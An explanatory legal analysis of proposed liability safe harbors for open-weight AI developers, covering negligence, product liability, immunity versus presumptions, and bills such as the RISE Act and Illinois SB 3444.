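# Liability safe harbors for developers of open-weight AI models

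## What a safe harbor is and what open-weight developers can be sued for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A liability safe harbor is a legal rule that removes or reduces liability for a party that meets stated conditions. Legislators and advocacy groups have proposed safe harbors under which a developer who publishes weights would face fewer lawsuits, or none, after testing the model, publishing safety documents or keeping the model below some threshold of capability. The developer would get legal certainty in return for doing something the law cannot easily compel. For instance, legislators can require a company to file a test report, but it is much harder for them to ensure that the report is candid.

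Once a model's weights are public, nobody can roll back the existing copies or ensure that they all receive safety updates, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can patch it, withdraw it or monitor its use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes what open-weight developers give up in each of these areas, and adds that users have already produced thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a released model's behavior. The person who fine-tunes a model and the deployer, who puts it to use in a product or service, are usually strangers to the developer.

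Another proposal goes by the same name and protects different people. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, asked Congress to protect outsiders who probe AI systems for flaws. Such researchers risk account bans, because companies' terms of service prohibit much of this work, and they risk suits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter for that kind of harbor in March 2024. It shields the tester from the developer, whereas the harbors in question here shield the developer from people the model has harmed. The two also draw different support. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, collected public comments on AI accountability, and NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024)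 records a number of commenters in favor of protecting researchers and some who doubted that AI companies should get a harbor for harms their systems cause. (A researcher who downloads open weights needs no account, so the threat of a ban mostly concerns closed models.)

### Negligence

Most of the exposure comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that tort law is set by each state in the United States and by each member state in the European Union. A developer's liability therefore depends on the jurisdiction.

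Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a developer might release an open-weight model after little testing, a stranger might remove its refusals, and a third person might use the modified model to write malware that shuts down a clinic. To hold the developer liable, the clinic would have to prove four things.

A negligence claim would start with duty. In principle, everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to harm people or property, although *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that policymakers may need to clarify how this duty applies to those who modify someone else's model. Under Florida law, which a federal court applied in 2025 to the chatbot company Character Technologies, a defendant owes a duty when its activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and it is in a position to control that risk. The control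 requirement matters a lot for open-weight developers, who have complete control until they upload the weights and almost none afterwards. A plaintiff would therefore do best to challenge the decision to release the model, while the developer would do best to focus on what happened after the release.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Under one well-known test, a developer is negligent if the probability of a harm times the size of the loss exceeds the burden of preventing it (P × L > B). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites this test but notes that scholars dispute it. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000, so a developer who skipped a $20,000 safety check that would have prevented it was negligent under this test. B is harder to calculate when the only effective precaution was to keep the weights private,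 because it then includes everything the public gains from an open release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a developer can always apply stronger safeguards to a closed model than to an open one. If a court judged reasonable care by the standard of a closed model, every open release would fall short.

Causation is probably the weakest part of the clinic's case. A defendant can argue that someone else's deliberate act broke the causal chain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects developers to say this about users who jailbreak a model, or trick it past its safeguards, and would allow the defense only where the jailbreak was sophisticated. OpenAI is making a related argument over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told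 a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. An open-weight developer knows even less about its users because it never sees their conversations. But it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee users removing safeguards when thousands of models stripped of them are already in circulation.

A clinic that had to close can easily show damage, the last element, but it may have trouble tracing that damage to a particular model. NTIA observed that people harmed by AI systems often lack proof that a system was involved at all, and with downloaded weights there is no central log to request.

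### Regulators and other plaintiffs

Government agencies can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), have declared that their existing powers cover automated systems. NTIA notes that the FTC has in some cases obtained the destruction of algorithms built on unlawfully obtained data. Such an order against an open-weight developer would apply to the developer's own copy of the model but not to copies held by others.

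State attorneys general are currently the more active threat. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued it in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the October suits is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The attorneys general also point out that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. An open-weight developer could face a similar suit if its model card, the public document describing a model's tests and limits, promised that the model would not discuss methods of self-harm with children and an attorney general showed that it did. Because such a case would depend on what the developer said about the model, the developer would be less able to defend itself by blaming a stranger who later altered the weights.

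Some claims are for neither negligence nor product liability. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit over statements by Google's Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI on the theory that ChatGPT practiced law without a license. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that this theory treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service, not as a manufacturer. A safe harbor that covered only negligence and product liability would not protect a developer from either kind of suit, or from suits by the attorneys general.

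### Product liability, and why software mostly escaped it

Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of the care taken. American courts apply it to many defective products, and a product can be defective in its manufacture, design, or instructions and warnings. For example, if a startup builds a medication app on a downloaded open-weight model and the app recommends a fatal dose, the patient's family might sue the model's developer for defective design without having to show that anyone was careless.

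Software companies have seldom had to worry about this, partly because of their licenses. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024), a digital-rights group's filing that also proposes a certification harbor for open models, compares software with physical products. Courts have generally let software developers disclaim liability for foreseeable defects, which the maker of a power tool or a toy generally cannot do. Microsoft's license for Windows excludes all implied warranties, and version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which covers a great deal of free software, places "the entire risk" of the program's quality and performance on the user.

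A developer releasing weights can copy such a clause into its own license, but the license is an agreement with the person who downloads the model. It doesn't bind the clinic in the earlier example, which never downloaded the model or agreed to the license. Political support for disclaimers is also not secure. The White House's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for legislation to stop software publishers with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract.

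Doubt about whether software is a product also protects developers. The Restatements, summaries of American common law that courts rely on, describe products mainly as tangible things, and courts have refused to treat ideas, words and images as products even when someone blamed a video game for a killing. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory is that software is not a product, but courts are starting to move away from it.

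The case usually cited is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. The company argued that the app was a service. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims, holding that the app was a product so far as those claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) interprets the ruling as extending to generative AI the reasoning courts had already applied to the design of social media platforms.

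That reasoning may only partly carry over from an app to a file of weights. Age checks and reporting tools are up to whoever builds the app. Without them, what remains is largely the model's output, which sounds much like the "ideas or expressions" that the court excluded. The human mannerisms are harder to classify, because a developer can train those into the weights themselves.

The court's treatment of Google, a second defendant, is closer to the open-weight situation and could both hurt and help open-weight developers. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component, the underlying language model, and that the model's humanlike character was a defect. The court let that claim go forward. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worried that on this reasoning anyone who supplies a language model for another company's product could be strictly liable for the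 harm that product does. (Goldman, a law professor, would have held that intangible things are never products.) The worry seems fair, but the ruling has limits that would help an open-weight developer. The court said that Character Technologies' use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not alone make Google a component supplier. It relied on allegations that Google had contributed its own technology to the design and had provided cloud computing fitted to the startup's needs. A developer who posts weights publicly and has no further dealings with the deployer is more like a company that only published similar technology. But published weights are the working component itself, and a court could find that difference decisive.

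The ruling also came early in the case, on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, as The Dispatch explains, a court assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks only whether she could win. Goldman thought the facts about Google's cloud services, for example, could look quite different once the court had evidence. Defendants elsewhere still dispute whether product claims can apply to chatbots. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for such claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has told the court in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. A San Francisco court is coordinating a group of ChatGPT cases, which numbered twelve when the coordination began in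 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

### What the relief is worth

The value of a safe harbor depends on how much liability it removes. In all of these cases, the company that built the app or chatbot also ran it for users. The liability of a developer who only publishes weights is largely untested. That developer might face almost no liability if courts treat weights as information and modification by strangers as a break in causation, or a great deal if they adopt the component theory and treat the stripping of safeguards as foreseeable.

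This makes it hard to estimate what the bargain is worth. A developer who expects to win any lawsuit has little reason to pay for months of outside testing to avoid one. But lawsuits cost money even when the defendant wins, and plaintiffs tend to sue whoever can pay. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Manus, a Chinese AI agent. If Manus had caused harm, the easiest target would have been the American company Anthropic, however little Anthropic was to blame. When an anonymous user has altered an open model, the original developer may be the only party a plaintiff can find. Garcia and colleagues at Public Knowledge argue that legal ambiguity weighs most heavily on people with few resources, which would include small developers. So certainty has some value even if the underlying liability turns out to be slight. How much a developer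 would do to get that certainty probably depends on whether it has assets worth suing for.

A safe harbor's value to developers depends on the liability it shields them from, which lawmakers can change. The National Cybersecurity Strategy recommended safe harbors together with new liability rules for software, which gave companies a reason to want protection. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would declare AI systems to be products, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes, and would make a safe harbor from product claims more valuable. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive already classifies software as a product subject to no-fault liability when someone supplies it commercially. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, the directive does not cover free and open-source software that people write or share non-commercially. A company that sells a service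 built around its open model therefore has a definite liability to bargain over in Europe. A hobbyist may have none if bare weights count as open-source software, but Public Knowledge's filing compares them to freeware, a finished program distributed without its source code.

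## How immunity, defenses and presumptions change a lawsuit

Suppose the malware in the earlier example shuts down a whole chain of clinics and costs them $40 million. This time the lab that released the weights had tested the model and published a safety report. The clinics can't identify the stranger who removed the model's refusals, and the criminal who wrote the malware has no money, so they sue the lab for negligence.

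The lab's expected liability is $40 million multiplied by the clinics' chance of winning, and each form of relief lowers that chance by a different amount. The percentages here are illustrative. Under ordinary negligence, the clinics might have a 30% chance, for an expected liability of $12 million. Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court would assume the lab had taken reasonable care until the clinics brought enough evidence against it. Their chance might then fall to 15% and the expected liability to $6 million. If the clinics had to prove recklessness, meaning conscious disregard of a serious risk, the figures might be 3% and $1.2 million. Immunity bars the claim however careless the lab was, so the expected liability is zero.

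An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the defendant proves certain facts, such as compliance with a testing standard. Its value to the lab depends on how likely the lab is to prove those facts. If the lab had an 80% chance of proving compliance, the clinics would have a 6% chance of winning (20% of 30%), and the lab's expected liability would be $2.4 million. If the lab had only a 50% chance, its expected liability would be back at $6 million.

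| Form of relief | Who has to prove what | What the clinics can learn through discovery | What they can still win | Expected liability (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: compliance is only evidence of care | Clinics prove a lack of reasonable care | The lab's internal records | Full damages | $12 million |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Clinics bring evidence against the presumption and prove a lack of care | The same records | Full damages | $6 million |
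| Affirmative defense | Lab proves that it complied | The same records, including those on compliance | Full damages if the defense fails | $2.4 million |
| Recklessness standard | Clinics prove conscious disregard of a serious risk | The same records, if the case survives dismissal | Full damages if they prove recklessness | $1.2 million |
| Immunity | Lab shows that the immunity covers the claim | Often nothing | Nothing on the barred claims | $0 |

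### The motion to dismiss

The lab can first ask the court to dismiss the case soon after the complaint is filed, before either side has had to hand over documents. Immunity is most valuable at this stage, provided the judge can apply it without investigating what the lab did.

American courts have a lot of experience with immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people post. CircleID's *Is 47 USC 230(c) an Immunity or an Affirmative Defense* (2013) describes how a defendant could use Section 230 to end litigation "right out of the gate." Goldman's *2023 Quick Links* lists a Nevada case in which the judge allowed no discovery because Section 230 raised a pure question of law. In an Arizona case on the same list, the judge saw facts from which a jury could find that the defendants had created the website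 content themselves, which put their immunity in doubt.

A developer relying on a conditional safe harbor would often run into the same trouble as the Arizona defendants. Under Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would escape liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol before release, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A judge can confirm from a website that the developer published the documents. But whether it followed the protocol depends on what its staff did, and the clinics could allege that the staff skipped a step.

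(SB 3444 would not help the lab in this case anyway. A critical harm under the bill means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, and the clinics lost $40 million. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.)

Even a statute that uses the word "immunity" may not spare the lab a trial. Federal courts distinguish immunity from suit, which is a right not to stand trial, from immunity from liability, which only means the defendant does not have to pay. If a judge wrongly denies immunity from suit, the defendant can usually appeal at once. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is only a defense to liability, so it refused to hear Meta's pretrial appeal in litigation involving thousands of suits over Facebook and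 Instagram. The opinion, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (FindLaw), explains that Congress normally has to grant immunity from suit explicitly. Its examples include an antitrust statute that spares certain defendants the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial" and the PREP Act, which makes suppliers of vaccines and other emergency medical products "immune from suit and liability."

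The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill, has weaker wording. It would make a developer that published certain documents "immune from civil liability" for errors its product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The bill does not mention suits, discovery or trial.

The Supreme Court had drawn the same distinction in February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. A private detention company claimed immunity from a suit over its labor policies because the government had authorized them. The Court held that this was a defense on the merits, because it protected a contractor only if the contractor had acted within lawful instructions. A defendant with such a defense can spend years in litigation before it can appeal. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, a former detainee sued soon after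 his detention in 2014, the trial judge rejected the company's defense in 2022 after discovery, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the company could not appeal until the trial court had finished.

A lab could argue that an AI safe harbor is an immunity because it doesn't depend on whether the lab acted lawfully, since it would cover even a negligent lab that had published the right documents. But Justice Alito pointed out in a separate opinion in *Menocal* that the Court has refused to treat several defenses as immunities even though they didn't depend on whether the defendant's conduct was legal. So a harbor worded like the RISE Act would probably be a defense to liability in federal court, even though the bill uses the word "immune."

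### Discovery

If the case is not dismissed, the clinics can demand the lab's test results, emails and records of the decision to release. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) predicts that courts will consider a developer's actual practices, whether claimants learn of them from public information, audits or a subpoena. An engineer's email warning that an amateur could remove the safeguards in an afternoon might decide the case.

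Claimants need less from discovery when the weights are open. They can download the original model and pay an expert to show how easily its safeguards can be removed, before filing suit and without the lab's cooperation. This doesn't give them evidence of what the lab knew, which is most of what they must prove under a recklessness standard.

Safety documents that a lab publishes to qualify for a safe harbor can also help the people suing it. NTIA observed that information from audits and disclosures can help injured people understand what caused the harm and bring a claim, although it can also help a developer show that its process was defensible. If the safe harbor turns out not to apply, the clinics can quote the lab's safety report in their complaint.

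A presumption does not change discovery, because the clinics still need evidence to rebut it. An affirmative defense gives them an extra reason to request the lab's compliance records, and the lab would have trouble proving its defense if it withheld them.

Legislators can also restrict discovery directly, as Congress did in the PREP Act. The act lets claimants sue only for willful misconduct. Claimants must describe the misconduct specifically in their complaint, and they get no discovery until the court has ruled on motions to dismiss (Bexis, 2024). They must also supply sworn statements from themselves and an expert, and must already have tried and failed to get compensation through an administrative program. These suits start before a panel of three judges and are subject to special limits on damages (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2022).

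Under rules like these, the clinics would have to describe the lab's state of mind in detail before seeing any of its internal emails. Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act contains such rules. Both withhold protection from reckless developers, so claimants who plausibly alleged recklessness could probably get ordinary discovery on it. This makes the protection less valuable to developers than it appears from the text of either bill.

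### Who has to persuade the jury

At trial, the clinics must normally persuade the jury that the lab more likely than not failed to take reasonable care. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the clinics lose. The State Bar of Michigan's *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* states the general principle that whoever alleges a fact should bear the consequences of failing to prove it.

A lab that raises an affirmative defense has to prove it, so the defense would fail if the evidence about whether the lab ran the required tests were evenly balanced. The lab could still win by showing that it had been careful in other ways, or that the stranger's changes broke the chain of causation.

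SB 3444 and the RISE Act both leave open who would have to prove recklessness or its absence. If courts treated the whole harbor as an affirmative defense, the lab might have to prove that it had not been reckless. That would be much harder for the lab than waiting for the clinics to prove that it had been, and the clinics' chance would be higher than the 3% in the example.

A presumption of reasonable care is stranger, because the clinics already have to prove carelessness without it. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) describes the two main theories of what a presumption does. Under the first, the opponent has to prove that the presumed fact is probably false. Under the second, the "bursting bubble" theory, the presumption disappears once the opponent produces enough evidence for reasonable jurors to find the fact false.

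North Dakota has adopted the stronger version of the presumption. Minnesota has adopted the bursting-bubble version, according to the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*. In Indiana, a presumption leaves the burden of persuasion where it was but keeps some effect after contrary evidence comes in, according to Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules of Evidence* (2014).

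These differences matter a lot when a presumption works against a party who would otherwise have no burden, but they matter less here. Under ordinary negligence, the clinics must already produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury, so even North Dakota's rule adds nothing to their burden. The presumption might still help the lab in practice. In Minnesota, for instance, a judge may tell jurors that they can infer a fact from the evidence behind a presumption, though not that the law presumes it. But assuming that the presumption halves the clinics' chance of winning probably overstates its effect, unless the statute gives it extra force, for example by requiring clear and convincing evidence to overcome it.

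*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes full protection from tort claims over misuse for developers that a private body has certified. It also considers a presumption as a weaker substitute, but concedes that some companies might decline to take part if they were offered only that.

### When compliance is only evidence

Even without a safe harbor, the lab can tell the jury that it followed the applicable rules, but under the Restatement (Second) of Torts the jury can still find it negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. The Restatement (Third) has a similar rule for defective products. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld 2014) traces the principle to an 1892 case in which the Supreme Court held that a railroad's compliance with a safety statute did not settle whether it had been careful at a particular crossing.

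Geistfeld's explanation is that most safety rules are minimums that deal with only some of the relevant risks. Suppose a regulation requires the lab to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model passes. The clinics argue that the lab should also have spent $1.5 million on safeguards that are harder to remove. Those safeguards would have reduced the expected harm from biological weapons by $1 million and from malware by another $1 million. A regulator concerned only with biological weapons would have no reason to require them, because they cost more than the $1 million reduction in that harm. But a jury has to consider both risks, so it would compare the $1.5 million cost with the $2 million total reduction and could find the lab negligent even though it had complied with the regulation.

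Geistfeld argues that if regulators had considered both risks and rejected the safeguards as too expensive, courts would defer to that judgment and compliance would be a complete defense. Few AI rules are likely to meet this test soon. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires developers to disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and undergo audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. Requirements like these don't determine which safeguards an open-weight developer should pay for.

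Some scholars want courts to give more weight to compliance with regulations. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, argued that regulators have expertise and can assess a risk as a whole, whereas a jury sees only a single accident. Opponents reply that the regulatory process is also flawed. Their objection seems stronger when the industry helped write the safe harbor's conditions.

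The lab also could not win just by showing that other open-weight developers had skipped the same safeguards. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 tugboat case for the point that courts may expect reasonable measures even where they are not common practice.

### Proving recklessness

Under a recklessness standard, the clinics would have to prove that the lab knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, not just that a careful lab would have done more. Compliance therefore helps the defendant more than it does under negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer could answer a charge of recklessness by showing that it had followed professional standards, voluntary ethics guides and professional advice.

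But an open-weight developer could hardly deny foreseeing that users would strip the safeguards, so it would have to argue that the risk was not serious, perhaps because its tests showed that even the stripped model gave criminals little help with malware. A developer that had tested only the version with safeguards would find this hard to argue, and the 3% figure might be too low for such a developer.

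Liability protections differ in what a claimant must prove to overcome them. Under the PREP Act, claimants must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a standard that most claims are unlikely to meet, according to Trial Magazine. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a safe harbor that would be easier to overcome, because a developer would lose it for recklessness, gross negligence or deceit.

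### Legal costs and settlement

The vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, according to the same proposal, so the lab also has to consider what it costs to reach a verdict. Suppose taking the case through trial costs the lab $3 million and the clinics $2 million. Under a negligence standard, the lab expects to lose $15 million in total and the clinics expect to gain $10 million, so they would probably settle for an amount in between. Under a recklessness standard, the clinics would spend $2 million to pursue a claim worth $1.2 million, so they would be better off not suing unless they hoped for a quick settlement.

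On these numbers, a recklessness standard gives the lab most of the protection that immunity would. Under a conditional immunity that a judge can't apply until after discovery, the lab might still spend $2 million on legal fees, even if it is certain to win. A large company can afford that, but a small open-weight lab may not be able to. The small lab might do better under a narrower safe harbor whose conditions a judge could check quickly, before discovery.

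### Private claimants and attorneys general

A state attorney general could also sue over the release, for example if the lab's model card exaggerated how well its safeguards would hold up. Protection from the clinics' suit might not extend to this one. The harbor in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* covers only tort claims over users' misuse and leaves consumer protection law in force. Even the PREP Act does not protect companies from injunctions or federal agency enforcement, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Immunity from Liability Under the US PREP Act for Medical Countermeasures* explains.

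Many provisions that people call safe harbors protect a developer only when the attorney general sues under a particular statute. If that statute's maximum penalty is $1 million, the harbor saves the lab at most $1 million, and the lab still faces $12 million in expected liability to the clinics. This gap is serious for an open-weight developer because there is no cap on the damage that strangers can do with a downloaded model.

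A law that creates no private right of action does not necessarily prevent private suits on other grounds. Only the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency will enforce SB 315, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, the clinics could not sue the lab simply for violating it. They could still sue for negligence unless another provision prevented it, and a violation might help their case. Geistfeld notes that courts routinely treat the violation of a safety statute as proof of negligence, even when the statute creates no private claim. The clinics would still have to connect the violation to their loss, which would be difficult if the lab had merely filed a report late.

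The RISE Act does not distinguish between private and public plaintiffs. It would displace state-law claims over the errors it covers, possibly including an attorney general's, but it makes an exception for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. An attorney general could probably still sue over a model card that the lab knew was false. If the lab had honestly overestimated its safeguards, the state might have no claim for the model's errors in professional use.

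## Publishing safety documents in return for immunity

The RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444 would both protect a developer from lawsuits in return for publishing documents about its model. Neither bill requires the model to pass a test. The RISE Act covers everyday mistakes in professional work and SB 3444 covers only catastrophes, so they would protect an open-weight developer from different kinds of lawsuits.

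### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill could protect AI developers from lawsuits, but only when a "learned professional" uses their product to serve a client. Such a professional holds a license, owes the client a duty of care and exercises independent judgment when using tools. Suppose a doctor uses the medication app from the earlier example, which a startup built on a downloaded open-weight model, and the app recommends a fatal dose. The bill could protect both the startup and the model's developer from a suit by the patient's family. It would protect neither if the patient had used the app alone at home.

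In the text published by U.S. Congress, the bill's definition of an "error" includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. This is a little odd, because foreseeability is normally a reason to hold a developer liable, but here it helps qualify the output for immunity. A false output that nobody could have foreseen might not qualify, unless it also counts as a failure to do something the product is represented as able to do. A developer would rarely need immunity for an unforeseeable output under negligence, but might under strict liability.

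To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a "model specification" before deployment. The card covers training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. It must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers." The family could dispute who those peers are, since a ten-person lab could be compared with other small labs or with the largest AI companies. The specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including system prompts that users never see, any constitution the developer used in training, and the guidance it gave to people who rated the model's answers. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must give a written reason for each redaction. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

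The developer must update these documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. Suppose the developer learns on March 1 that its model confuses two drugs with similar names, and never updates the card. If the confusion kills a patient on March 20, the developer keeps its immunity because the deadline has not passed. If it kills a patient on April 20, the developer loses its immunity for that death, provided the missing update was a proximate cause. If a patient dies on April 20 from an unrelated error, the missing update does not affect the developer's immunity for that death.

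Senator Cynthia Lummis argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules add to the uncertainty and discourage investment. Under her bill, doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for their advice, and the model card would help them decide when to rely on a tool. Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI," because developers would have to earn their protection through disclosure.

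American courts already apply a similar rule to prescription drugs, where a manufacturer can usually satisfy its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. That rule covers only warnings, while the RISE Act would also protect a developer that trained or tested its model carelessly, as long as it was not reckless.

The bill would also leave some patients with nobody to sue. Suppose a model's errors cause $10 million in harm to patients, and reasonably careful doctors would have caught the errors responsible for $7 million of it. Patients could recover that $7 million from the doctors who missed them. They would bear the other $3 million themselves, even if the developer could have prevented it with $500,000 of extra testing. Without the bill, they could sue the developer for negligence.

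The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### An open release under the RISE Act

An open-weight developer can publish a model card as easily as any other developer. But releasing weights does not reveal where the training data came from or what instructions the raters received, and a lab may still want to keep both secret. The bill allows redactions only for trade secrets, so fear of a copyright suit over the data would not by itself justify one.

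The developer must also "continuously" maintain the documents. A startup that goes bankrupt and lets its website expire could lose its immunity while thousands of copies of its model are still in use. A university lab could have the same problem after its funding ends.

An open-weight developer would have less to report after release than a closed one. A company that runs its own chatbot can see failures in users' conversations and may have to update its documents each time it finds a new failure. A developer that only publishes weights learns about failures from complaints and published research. The bill does not require anyone to look for failures, so a developer would have fewer updates to make if it knew less about how people use its model.

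A startup that fine-tunes the model for its medication app also becomes a developer, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who modifies a product or sells it under their own name. To get immunity, the startup would have to publish its own model card and specification.

The original developer's position is much less clear. The family could argue that the fine-tuned app is a separate product for which the original developer has published no card. The developer could hardly have written one, since it doesn't know how the startup trained the app. It could reply that the app is a new version of its own product, and that its duty to update the card never arose because it did not deploy that version. If a court agreed with the family, the developer would have no immunity for most products that other companies build by fine-tuning its model, whereas a ruling for the developer would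 give it immunity for a product its card does not describe.

### Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, which would relieve frontier developers of liability for "critical harms" under the conditions described earlier. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, summarized the bill as covering any disaster with 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, including those involving weapons of mass destruction.

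The text published by the Illinois General Assembly is narrower. A harm of that size counts only if it involves a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if an AI model does something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. If the malware in the earlier example had caused $2 billion in damage instead of $40 million, the lab would probably still have no protection, because a human criminal wrote and used the malware. The lab might be protected if an AI agent had planned and carried out the attack by itself.

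The bill also protects only developers that have trained at least one frontier model, defined as a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations or whose computing cost more than $100 million. Which models meet these cutoffs will change as training gets cheaper. A lab that spends $5 million training an open-weight model would therefore not be protected, however good its safety documents were, and neither would someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model without having trained one.

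Among the developers that qualify, the richest benefit most from immunity. Suppose a critical harm causes $5 billion in losses. A lab with $200 million in assets and no insurance can lose at most $200 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. A company with $100 billion in assets could have to pay all of it.

The safety protocol required for this relief needs only a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses, what it might do if a model crosses them, and how it secures unreleased weights. The developer sets the thresholds itself. It also has to explain "whether and how" it will use outside evaluators, so it could comply by explaining that it won't use any. The transparency report summarizes the test results and the developer's steps to address any risks it found. The developer can redact trade secrets, proprietary information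 and security details from either document and, unlike under the RISE Act, doesn't have to justify the redactions.

A developer can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, between a new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A company that evaluates a closed model and later publishes the weights of an equally capable one would have trouble claiming that it foresaw no difference, because other people can remove the open model's safeguards, which can increase the risk.

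### Other ways to qualify, and the expiry clause

A developer that has produced a similar safety protocol could also qualify by committing to the European Union's safety and security rules for AI models, which come from codes of practice under Article 56 of the AI Act. It could instead sign an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation, or comply with another state's similar framework.

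OpenAI had already asked for something like this in California. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer to Governor Gavin Newsom, proposed that the state treat compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with its own rules. Companies would then not have to prove the same thing to several governments. SB 3444 would give developers in Illinois a much larger benefit, because those deemed to comply would also escape liability for a catastrophe.

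One part of the federal route would be easy for an open-weight developer, since an agency can download public weights. But the agency would also have to sign an agreement, and it might not have time to negotiate one with every lab. The bill does not require the agency to finish its evaluation before release or to find the model safe.

Read literally, these alternatives might excuse recklessness. A developer that uses one is deemed to have complied with the entire subsection containing the harbor, which also contains the rule against recklessly causing harm. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would be strange for a way to avoid paperwork to also protect reckless companies.

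Under the expiry clause, the act would stop applying if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers, even if the federal rules gave developers no protection from lawsuits. This is a serious problem for open releases. Suppose a developer published its weights in 2027, Congress passed a disclosure law in 2028, and someone used a copy of the model to make a weapon in 2030. The bill doesn't settle whether the developer would still be protected. A closed developer worried about losing its immunity could withdraw the model in 2028, but an open-weight developer couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

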